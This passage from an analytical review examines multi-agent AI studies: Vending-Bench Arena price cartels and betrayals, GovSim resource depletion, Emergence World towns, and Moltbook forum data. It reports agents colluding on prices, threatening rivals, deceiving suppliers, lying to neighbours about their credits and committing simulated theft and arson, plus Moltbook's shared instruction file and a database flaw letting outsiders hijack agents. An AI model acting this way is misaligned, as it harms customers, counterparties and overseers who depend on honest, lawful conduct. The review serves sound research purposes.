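Discussion can also make results slightly steadier. In *MADIAVE* (2025), models inferred product details that a listing did not state, then reconsidered their answers after one round of debate. For GPT-4o, the variation in accuracy between runs fell from 0.55% to 0.45% of the average. Two other models also became steadier, while a weaker one could become less steady. These tasks had right answers, which may have helped the agents converge. Overall accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, so this is only weak evidence that debate stabilises particular decisions.

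### Why a positive λ does not prove chaos

Shimao and colleagues describe their λ as a practical index of instability, not a proof of mathematical chaos, and they do not claim that every committee is unstable. A positive λ shows that the gap tended to grow, but a gap that grew by the same amount in each round would also give a positive λ. Steady growth is hard to tell from exponential growth when there are only 17 rounds of growth and the distance has a maximum. Jaca and colleagues have a similar problem because their texts separated in sudden jumps, which an exponential curve usually fitted poorly. They therefore recommend also measuring how many tokens pass before the first difference.

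In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) built a system to which the standard tests for chaos do apply. The software averaged the numerical representations of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token, and fed the average back into the model. The prompt stayed fixed, and each new average replaced the last, so the context never grew and the same equation applied at every step.

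Jones calculated λ directly from this equation for a small Qwen model while varying the temperature and an adjustment to the model's internal state. In one range of settings, about 30% of the combinations met the test for chaos, and most of the others settled into repeating loops. When Jones changed only how the software grouped the calculations into batches, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Both kinds of run had rounding errors, but the errors usually grew only in the chaotic runs. These results do not establish that a committee's discussions are chaotic, because a committee chooses whole tokens and adds them to a growing transcript.

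## Simulated markets and towns: agents that each pursue their own goal

Agents in simulated markets and towns look after themselves, as competing businesses with separate bank balances do, rather than working on one decision together like the members of a committee. One agent can gain at another's expense. The simulations run for weeks or for a simulated year, which is long enough for agents to make agreements and break them.

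### A price agreement broken by one cent

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave over long periods without supervision, has models run simulated vending machines. *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, set prices and answer customers. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

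In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena. According to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a longer retelling in Ukrainian, describes what followed. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day it sent Sol an angry email accusing it of manipulation, but added that it would not report Sol to head office because undercutting was competition, not fraud. Opus then matched Sol's price of $2.14. Sol responded by complaining to management and asking for a fine or disqualification. The management address sent the same automatic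 reply to every message and never intervened.

### Why the cut paid

Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Suppose they buy 90 bottles of water a day, an invented figure, and split evenly between machines that charge the same price.

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
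| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 |
| All three charge $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 |
| All three charge $1.51 | $0.30 | $0.30 |

Joining the agreement pays if the others keep to it. Once they have joined, breaking it pays much more. With n sellers, a cost of c and an agreed price of p, a seller that cuts its price by ε earns more that day whenever

p − ε − c > (p − c)/n

Here the left side is 64 cents and the right side is about 22 cents, so the condition holds easily. Matching the cut is also the best reply for Opus, because it then earns $19.20 a day instead of $0. If the sellers kept undercutting one another by a cent, they would reach $1.51 after 64 cuts, and all three would earn almost nothing.

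Undercutting is less profitable if Sol's rivals retaliate, so Sol's decision depends on how it expects them to respond. Its first day of undercutting brings in an extra $38.10. If the others then sold at cost for the rest of the year, Sol would lose $19.50 a day compared with the agreement, and its gain would be gone in two days. Opus only matched the price, which costs Sol 30 cents a day, so the gain would last 127 days. Mild retaliation therefore does little to deter undercutting. A fixed end date also weakens an agreement, because nobody can punish a cut made on the last day.

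The wording of the goal may also matter. Both Сизов and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describe the task as making more money than the other models. A seller whose only goal is to finish first is no worse off when all three earn 30 cents less.

The water episode is misleading because its two main models showed the reverse pattern overall. Across all the July runs, Opus broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's report on Andon's post. These totals may also mislead, because a model that joins more agreements has more chances to break them.

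Solo results may not predict results in the Arena. On its own, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs and Sol averaged $9,619. (TechRepublic reports the first figure as a competitive result, but Andon's leaderboard lists it as the solo score.) In the Arena, Sol finished slightly ahead, with about $7,400 to Opus's $7,000 and Kimi's $3,200, according to TechFeed. The change in order could be due to chance, since the leaderboard gives a spread of about $2,100 either side of Opus's solo average.

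### Agreements that held

Price agreements had lasted longer in some earlier rounds. Claude World describes a February 2026 round in which Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel, a group of sellers that fix prices. The cartel charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In May, Opus 4.8 accepted a similar deal, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly".

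| Round in 2026 | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and three rivals | Opus 4.6 organised a cartel and all three joined |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed every one, Opus 4.8 accepted some, GPT-5.5 refused |
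| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | The three models broke 14 truces in all |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

Several things changed from round to round, and Andon did not vary them one at a time. One was whether agents threatened to punish price cuts. When a competitor called Eastport dropped its prices in one of the May simulations, Opus 4.8 warned that it and a partner had "far deeper reserves" and that Eastport "would bleed out first" in a price war. This kind of threat makes a price cut unprofitable, and Opus 5 made no similar threat over the water.

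The outcome of a price agreement also depends on whether every seller joins. If two sellers agree on a high price and a third stays out, they lose their customers to the third. In the June round, reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 turned down every proposal, and Fable 5, which made all of them, finished last. The proposals may not be why it finished last, since Fable 5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 when it ran a machine alone.

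A cartel can also hold because one of its members is bad at business. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 priced a Coke well above its competitors' prices and refused to lower it even after sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". A seller like that would stick to an agreed minimum price whether or not it benefited from the agreement. Opus 4.8 itself judged that the collusion had held perfectly, and it wrote this only a few steps after raising its prices.

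Fable 5 seems more inclined to collude than Opus 4.8, but the evidence is thin. Because five Arena runs are so few, Andon ran 24 more business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Even if both models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that wide would turn up about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

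Even a single model does not behave consistently. Opus 4.8 once reasoned that messaging competitors about prices "is allowed in this sim" and went ahead. Elsewhere it reasoned that colluding was "probably against the rules" and held back. Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", so a tester who asked at the start whether it would fix prices would have received a clear no. Later in the same run, it considered price-fixing as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

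These notes offer evidence on whether the agents were pursuing profit or acting out a familiar story about ruthless business. They contain many stock business phrases, but also calculations about margins, reserves and the risk of punishment, which suggests real optimisation. They also show that the models often knew no customer was real. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The instructions in a spring 2026 round, which told models to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, also encouraged ruthless behaviour. It is therefore unclear how often these models would fix prices for a real shop.

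Newer models do not necessarily collude more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in any of the September round's four games, but all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and had also earned the most of the three models in the solo test, so this time the solo test did predict the winner.

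### Earlier experiments on prices and shared resources

Sellers can push prices up without exchanging a message, as the booksellers' programs on Amazon did. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market over many rounds. The agents saw past prices and sales but could not talk to each other, and they still settled on prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed how far above that level the prices were. Newer models in the Arena can negotiate openly, which makes it easier to reach an agreement that one side can then exploit.

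GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), applies the same tension to a shared resource. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills completely, so they can repeat this indefinitely. If one agent takes 20 while the others still take 10, only 40 remain, and the stock recovers to 80. That agent has gained an extra 10 tons, but the five can now take only 8 tons each per month without shrinking the stock further, unless they first catch less to let it recover.

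Most of the models Piatti and colleagues tested emptied the lake or ruined the equivalent resource in two other versions. Even the best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk, and better again when they were told to first consider what would happen if everyone acted as they planned to. That instruction puts the effect on the group into each agent's context, which a purely local goal leaves out. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the survival rate is out of date, but the incentive to take 20 tons is the same for any model.

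### Five towns with the same rules

Agents in a market have one number to maximise. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) instead placed agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The company behind it, Emergence AI, set up five copies of the town, each with ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The characters, jobs, rules and starting resources were the same in all five.

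Agents in these towns need credits to stay alive. An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging requires credits, and each agent starts with three. The main way to earn more is to present achievements to the other residents, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal up to ten from another agent nearby. They can pass laws at the town hall, where a proposal needs the support of 70% of the residents.

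| Town | Alive at the end | Violations as a share of all actions | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | about 1.4% | 15 |

The violations are mainly punches, thefts and arson, and the figure for the mixed town is calculated from the rates for each model. The crime rate alone does not explain which towns died out, because the four single-model towns cover every combination of high or low crime with survival or extinction. Grok's agents were all dead within four days and committed 180 crimes, according to the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026). Gemini's agents broke the rules at a slightly higher rate and all survived, while GPT-5-mini's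 hardly broke any and all died.

GPT-5-mini's town also failed, but with less conflict. Agents die only when they run out of energy or the town votes to remove them. These agents never voted on any proposal, so all ten must have run out of energy. A group can therefore collapse without its members harming one another, if they depend on one another for income and don't organise to provide it.

Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Agents told their neighbours that they had no credits and would shut down without help, when records showed they had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in Claude's town, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. But a plea sent to five neighbours counts as five lies. The 29 messages first flagged in Claude's town came from only about six episodes, and 11 of them were from declared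 experiments in spreading false claims. Claude's agents also lived almost four times as long as Grok's, so they had more time to lie.

The audit behind these figures found far less corruption in Grok's town than the agents' conversations suggested. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. When the researchers compared these offers with the records of payments and votes, they found no completed bribes and only two completed vote trades in all five towns. One trade involved no money, and in the other the recipient returned the payment.

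### How many runs, and how many kinds of town

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and published one representative run of each. They report that the numbers varied between runs but that the general character of each town did not. If so, the differences between towns are repeatable effects of the model, and variation between runs is modest. However, they do not give the exact number of runs or any figures from the unpublished ones, so readers cannot check how similar the runs were. They make no statistical claims about which model is better and describe their observations as illustrations.

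The paper claims that the towns ended in a small number of distinct attractors. This is harder to accept, because all five towns started from the same conditions, and evidence for an attractor has to come from many starting points. The paper's labels for the towns also conflict with the definitions in its appendix. It labels Claude's town "stable deliberative governance", Grok's "collapse", and GPT-5-mini's "dysfunction without governance". The appendix defines a collapsed town as one where fewer than half of the agents are still operating before the 15 days are up, and a dysfunctional town as one with its population intact. GPT-5-mini's town had no survivors and the mixed town had three, so three of the five towns collapsed by those definitions.

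"Deliberative" also overstates what happened in Claude's town, where 98% of votes were in favour even though the prompt told agents not to simply vote for everything. This may reflect the agreeableness that models show in long conversations with each other. The voting procedure probably inflated the figure, because a proposal passed automatically after the sixth vote in favour, and opponents who had not yet voted could no longer do so.

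The comparison between models has a few more weaknesses. Grok ran in a version that does not reason before it acts, which might matter a good deal when an agent is deciding whether to punch someone. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini were their makers' cheaper models, and all four models in the comparison are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The town results therefore describe these models at these settings and can't be extended to each company's other models.

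### The part the script played

According to the blog alphai.cz (2026), readers should treat the results with caution because so much depends on the tools, economy and rules that the developers built, but the comparison is still useful because only the model differed between towns. The prompts, which Akkil and colleagues published, support both points.

Each agent had to keep up its "influence", and its prompt listed ways to do so, including writing good blog posts and asserting "social dominance" by punching, intimidating, kissing or hugging people. The same passage described physical violence as criminal. The description of the arson tool told agents to use it only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included such tools to create moral dilemmas. An agent that sets a fire in this town is using an option that its prompt presents as part of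 a drama.

Some characters were also written to cause trouble. Anchor, the conflict mediator, had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict" and to treat complacency as the enemy. The suggested methods included physical confrontations. In Grok's town, another agent punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back, shouting "punch the complacency out!" This is a clear case of in-context imitation, because the line comes almost straight from Anchor's instructions.

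Claude's agents had the same job descriptions as Grok's, which gave both towns the same themes, but the model determined whether those themes led to crimes or legislation. The resource strategist, Flora, was supposed to build an economy in which doing nothing is expensive. In Grok's town, Flora complained about stagnation and tax evaders and then stole Anchor's credits. In Claude's town, Flora proposed a tax on inactive agents, and the others voted for it. Claude's Anchor proposed a law requiring public research claims to be testable.

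The model, the prompt and the available actions each account for part of the agents' behaviour, but the experiment varied only the model. Running Grok's town again with plain job descriptions, or without the remark about social dominance, would show how much of the violence the wording caused. The prompt also told each agent which model it was running on, so an agent might act to match its model's reputation. Swapping the names would be an easy way to test this.

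### What changed in the mixed town

Akkil and colleagues use the mixed town to argue their main conclusion, that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. They say safety is therefore a property of the whole system, and testing each model alone is not enough. Their best example is Kade, a Claude agent whose counterpart in the all-Claude town took 1,826 actions without a violation. In the mixed town, Flora, which ran on Gemini there, burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

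Those are Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. At that rate, one would expect about 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions, and none about a quarter of the time, so the difference between the two towns could be luck. The towns also differed in that nobody in the all-Claude town burned down Kade's home. Claude may have been disposed to respond to arson the same way in both towns. If so, a test of a single agent could find that disposition, as long as the test included the arson.

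The Grok agents' behaviour changed much more. They broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they were only with each other and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to a law-abiding majority restraining them, but elsewhere describe the Claude agents in the same town as surrounded by a majority that often broke the rules. Neither description fits well, because two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations.

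Grok's roles changed along with its neighbours. In Grok's own town, the early fighting was between Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. In the mixed town, Grok ran only one of these three, Blackbox, and Gemini ran the other two. This could have made Grok look calmer and Gemini worse. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Blackbox, which threw the first punch in Grok's town, broke the rules in only 1.4% of its actions in the mixed one. Less retaliation may be part of the reason, since an agent isn't drawn into a long fight if its target doesn't hit back.

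An agent's role and model together still leave much of its behaviour unexplained. Anchor and Flora both ran on Gemini, and Anchor had the most combative job description, but it broke the rules in 0.6% of its actions, compared with 7.8% for Flora. The researchers could separate these influences by rotating the models through the ten roles and repeating each arrangement several times. Without that, the difference between Anchor and Flora could come from their roles, from chance, or from which agents happened to be nearby on the first day.

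Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, or that the behaviour had reached its natural limit. Another possibility is that fewer agents were left to commit crimes or be victims of them.

As the population shrank, the remaining agents proposed creating a new one called Lux. The town hall's shared records marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The agents still spent several days preparing for it. They adopted a welcome protocol, passed a law about preserving the town's founding history and published a letter to Lux saying that its arrival changed everything. The wrong entry had reached every agent's context, and each new document about Lux gave the other agents more apparent evidence that it was real.

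Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, suggests that long-term coordination tends either to lock in or to fail outright. The mixed town doesn't fit neatly into either outcome. It had the most votes and the most public writing of any town, and its residents used the widest range of tools, but seven of its ten agents died.

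## Moltbook: observing a public forum of AI agents

Moltbook, a public forum that launched in January 2026, looks much like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post. Thousands of people set up these agents, each with their own instructions. This makes Moltbook more realistic than an experiment but much harder to interpret. In the simulated towns, researchers wrote every agent's prompt and could check what it had read. Nobody can do this for all of Moltbook, so a strange post might come from an agent, its owner or a script.

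### How agents take part

Matt Schlicht created Moltbook by having an AI assistant write the code, and Meta bought the site in March. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works in the background on the owner's computer. The owner installs a file of instructions from Moltbook and confirms ownership by email and a post on X. The agent can then post, comment, vote and join "submolts", the forum's topic groups.

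Agents return to Moltbook on a schedule called the heartbeat. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that OpenClaw wakes the agent regularly, and the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. The agent looks at the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next check. The instructions at first set the interval between checks at four hours or more, then at 30 minutes from February 5.

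Whoever edits the checklist can change what thousands of agents do. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison warned in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* about what could happen if somebody broke into the site.

### The posts that made it famous

Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, calling for the end of humanity and inventing private languages. One post announced "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain", and a religion called Crustafarianism formed around crustaceans and the shedding of shells. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that the screenshots he was quoting were fake.

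In *Moltbook*, an Astral Codex Ten post written after the site's first weekend, Scott Alexander proposed a test of whether such posts mean anything. If one of the religions bans using tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether its members stop using them in their ordinary work that day. An agent can write about a belief without disrupting its work, whereas a day without tools would delay its owner's projects. People who study only the public forum can't run this test, because the ordinary work happens elsewhere.

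### Eight months of posts and comments

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, covering January 27 to October 6. The site was busiest at the start, with nearly 124,000 agents active in its peak week. The weekly number later fell more than tenfold, though agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day in October. Spam bots had flooded 0.8% of the posts with roughly 10 million comments, about half of all those stored, so the researchers excluded these posts.

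As on human forums, a few posts get most of the attention. The number of comments per post has a heavy tail, which means that enormous threads are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow. Among posts with at least 100 comments, the share with exactly n comments falls roughly as

n^(−2.22)

By the fitted curve, Moltbook threads with at least 1,000 comments are about 17 times rarer than those with at least 100. On Reddit, where the curve's exponent is between 1.7 and 1.9, they would be only five to eight times rarer. The Moltbook figure is approximate because a slightly different curve fits the full eight months better.

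Threads also lose attention quickly. De Marzo and colleagues measured how much a thread grows in each half-hour:

γ(t) = average of [N(t) / N(t − 30 minutes)] − 1

where N(t) is the number of comments a post has received by age t. This growth fell roughly as 1/t, as it does for conversations on Twitter. Most threads went quiet within a few hours, while a few lasted for days.

Voting differs more clearly from human behaviour. On Reddit, upvotes rise roughly in proportion to comments, but on Moltbook they rise as the number of comments to the power 0.79. A thread with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues tested several possible reasons, but the cause is still unknown. Downvotes made up only 0.3% of votes, too few to explain the gap, and the author's standing, the age of the post and how contentious it was did not explain it either.

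Moltbook threads also get wider as they grow, but they stay shallow. A thread's depth is its longest chain of replies, and its width is the largest number of comments at any one level. A thread with twice as many comments is more than twice as wide but only about 7% deeper. Even in threads with 25 to 99 comments, the median depth is three.

Agents on Moltbook seldom reply to agents that reply to them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that about 20% of reply links ran both ways in the first three and a half days. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% over 40 days. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Moltbook with Reddit, also describes most Moltbook exchanges as one-way broadcasts.

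| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent for comments per post | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 (Reddit) |
| How thread growth changes with age | power of −1.23 | about −1 (Twitter) |
| How upvotes grow with comments | power of 0.79 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Links between accounts that run both ways | 3% to 20% | 22% to 60% |

The last row is a rough comparison, because some of the human figures count followers rather than replies.

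### Whether agents change one another

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether agents change after spending time on the forum. They converted each post into an embedding and tracked the daily average. The average soon settled, but individual posts stayed varied, so the forum did not narrow to a few subjects.

The researchers then looked for influence on single agents. In one test, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and checked whether its next ten posts moved towards the popular ones. The measured shift was no larger than the one they found after shuffling the scores at random. In another, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar than the earlier ones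 to the post it had commented on.

These tests look for lasting change, but there is little reason to expect it, because a post that has left an agent's context can affect the agent only through saved notes. An agent could copy a phrase from a thread it is reading and show no sign of it the next day. The voting test is also weak because about 54% of posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had no upvotes. In many groups of ten, the "best" three posts would have scored much the same as the rest. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) mentions an analysis that found the opposite, with agents shifting towards the kind of content that earned upvotes.

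Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook has the form of social media without its function. In 91% of threads that received comments, the original author never took part. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds. An automatic classifier found no argumentative connection between 65% of comments and the messages they replied to, and outright disagreement was almost absent.

Their evidence about the instructions is more informative about causes. They recovered 41 old versions of Moltbook's instruction files from a web archive and compared activity before and after each change.

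| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| February 8 | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | Actions by new agents on their first day fell from 33 to 4 on average |
| February 14 | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" submolt | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from about 24,000 to 4,000 a day |
| Around March 1 | New rule: "Do NOT post just because it's been a while" | Posts per day fell by 48% |
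| Around March 1 | Replying to activity on one's own posts became the top priority | Authors still took part in only about 13% of threads |

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents carry out explicit steps and ignore general advice. The last row doesn't fit this well, although they had only four days of data after that change. Moltbook's software could also enforce the limits on new agents whether or not the agents read them. Cryptocurrency posts fell partly because the site was quieter, since their share of posts in the submolt dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

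Still, shared instructions can produce a collective outcome without agents influencing one another. The "general" submolt held 63% of all posts. Much of that was automated cryptocurrency spam, but every example post in the instruction files also used "general", so agents could end up posting there without having read one another's posts.

The checklist included commenting but did not include upvoting until March, which might also explain why agents upvote so little. But it does not explain the exponent of 0.79, because a general reluctance to vote would reduce upvotes by the same proportion in small and large threads, leaving the exponent at 1. The exponent also stayed below 1 for months after the instructions changed.

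### Imitating forums or imitating one another

Willison thinks the strange posts are mostly learned imitation. He told the New York Times that one bot wonders if it is conscious and the others "just play out science fiction scenarios they have seen in their training data". The Economist suggested something similar, noting that training data contains many social media conversations. Copies of Claude also drift towards the subject of consciousness when they talk to each other without a task, so agents could plausibly bring it to the forum themselves. But Moltbook's instructions also suggested starting a discussion about "AI/agent life", and some of the agents that posted about consciousness may just have been following them.

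The phrase "my human", which agents use for their owners, has a similar history. Holtz counted it about 94 times per 1,000 messages. The platform's instructions invited agents to share something they had "helped your human with today". Their use of the phrase is at least partly in-context imitation, but they could have copied it from the instructions rather than from their peers.

Thousands of identical messages on Moltbook more likely came from scripts than from agents copying one another, because a language model that imitates a message usually changes some of the words. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages in the first days were exact duplicates. The seven most common texts together appeared 9,639 times, or about 7.5% of all messages. (Holtz gives 16.1%, which does not match the paper's own counts.) At least three of the seven were advertisements, two for a Trump-themed cryptocurrency and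 one offering a way to make money.

Holtz also looked for reworded copies and found few. Among messages that were not exact duplicates, only 0.2% of random pairs shared more than half their words. But comparing random pairs is a poor way to find copies. Even if 4% of these messages were versions of a single text, only 0.16% of random pairs would contain two of them. Agents may therefore have imitated one another's posts more than this test suggests.

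To separate habit from copying, researchers need to know what each agent could see before it wrote, and Moltbook's public data doesn't include this. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, used records from a small public wiki where agents taking timed tests had left notes for one another. They studied 17 choices between two forms, such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed". The probability that an agent wrote form A was close to

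P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is the share of form A already on the page. An agent that sees only B still writes A with probability μ_A, and one that sees only A writes B with probability μ_B.

The sum μ_A + μ_B therefore measures habit, and the remainder measures in-context imitation. Agents behaved as if they followed habit 9% of the time for terms coined on the wiki, 23% for near-synonyms and 28% for choices such as capitalisation, and copied the page the rest of the time. Moltbook's agents may copy less, because the wiki agents were all doing similar tests and had to understand one another's notes, whereas an agent on Moltbook gains little by using the same words as the other agents.

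### The dispute over who wrote the posts

At the end of January, the security company Wiz discovered that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. People could publish as an "agent" with a simple web request, and outsiders could edit existing posts. 404 Media also reported that anyone could take control of the agents and post whatever they wanted. Moltbook fixed these flaws within hours of Wiz's warning, but it is now hard to prove who wrote any post from the first days.

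The ratio of 88 to 1 overstates how centralised the forum was, because most registered agents never posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues later found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, and all but eight had exactly one agent. But these accounts may belong to fewer than 106,916 people. At least half had no followers, and 71% had neither a profile picture nor a bio, as one would expect if some people had opened many accounts.

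Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. An agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while an owner might prompt it at any moment. Li calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (below 0.5), 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1), and the rest as unclear.

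Li also looked for the first account to raise each of six famous themes, and none was clearly autonomous. Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion and talk of consciousness each began with an irregular account. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account whose status was unclear, but such posts became seven times rarer after a 44-hour shutdown in early February. Li takes this as a sign that they depended on people. The phrase "my human" was in the instructions, and the evidence about secret languages was mixed.

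Irregular timing is weaker evidence of human influence than these figures suggest. An agent may wake on schedule without posting every time. If it posts at each check with probability q, its coefficient of variation is

√(1 − q)

so it scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks. One that posts half the time scores 0.71 and counts as unclear.

This alone can't push a score above 1, but an interruption can. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for two days before the shutdown and two days after it. If the 44-hour gap counts as one of its intervals, it scores about 1.4 and looks human-influenced. The move from four-hour to 30-minute checks could have a similar effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents they studied, many of which acted less than a minute apart, so accounts with irregular timing can be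 automated.

Li mainly checks the method against what happened after the shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Moltbook had reset every agent's login, so all of them needed their owners' help to return, and the first to come back may have had the most attentive owners. Li also attributes a rise in accounts with regular timing over the following days to agents that could return without their owners' help, which is hard to reconcile with the reset.

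The timing of posts is also ambiguous evidence of human involvement. Brach and colleagues cite an analysis in which activity peaked during North American and European business hours, suggesting that people triggered many of the posts. But agents running on laptops could produce the same pattern, because they stop when their owners close the laptops at night. The evidence against some viral screenshots is stronger. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

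De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was far too much activity for people to have controlled each interaction. They are surely right, but a script can post quickly without making decisions. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments Li collected up to February 5, nearly all on that day. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues more cautiously that public traces alone cannot show how far Moltbook's agents act on their own decisions.

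### Which findings survive if people steered many accounts

If people steered half of the accounts, it would most weaken claims about where an idea came from, because one owner can start a religion with a single prompt. It would also be hard to tell what agents choose to talk about when left alone.

The findings about the shape of the discussions are safer to rely on. Studies with different samples and different ways of handling spam all found shallow threads. The upvote exponent stayed between 0.755 and 0.873 in every subset that De Marzo and colleagues examined. But they defined those subsets by criteria such as the author's standing and the post's age, so a test on accounts that are probably autonomous would be more convincing.

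The effects of changing the instructions should also be real even if people steer some of the accounts. A new checklist should not change what an account posts if its owner dictates every post, so human steering would usually make these effects look smaller than they are.

The lack of adaptation is more doubtful, because an account that repeats its owner's script won't change in response to votes and replies, even if the model behind it would have responded to them. Li, Li and Zhou's results are therefore good evidence that the accounts changed little, but weaker evidence that language models are hard to influence.

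### Why human-like statistics do not show human-like causes

The regularities on Moltbook may arise because agents follow majorities and favour popular content, as De Marzo and colleagues suggest, but much simpler processes produce the same patterns.

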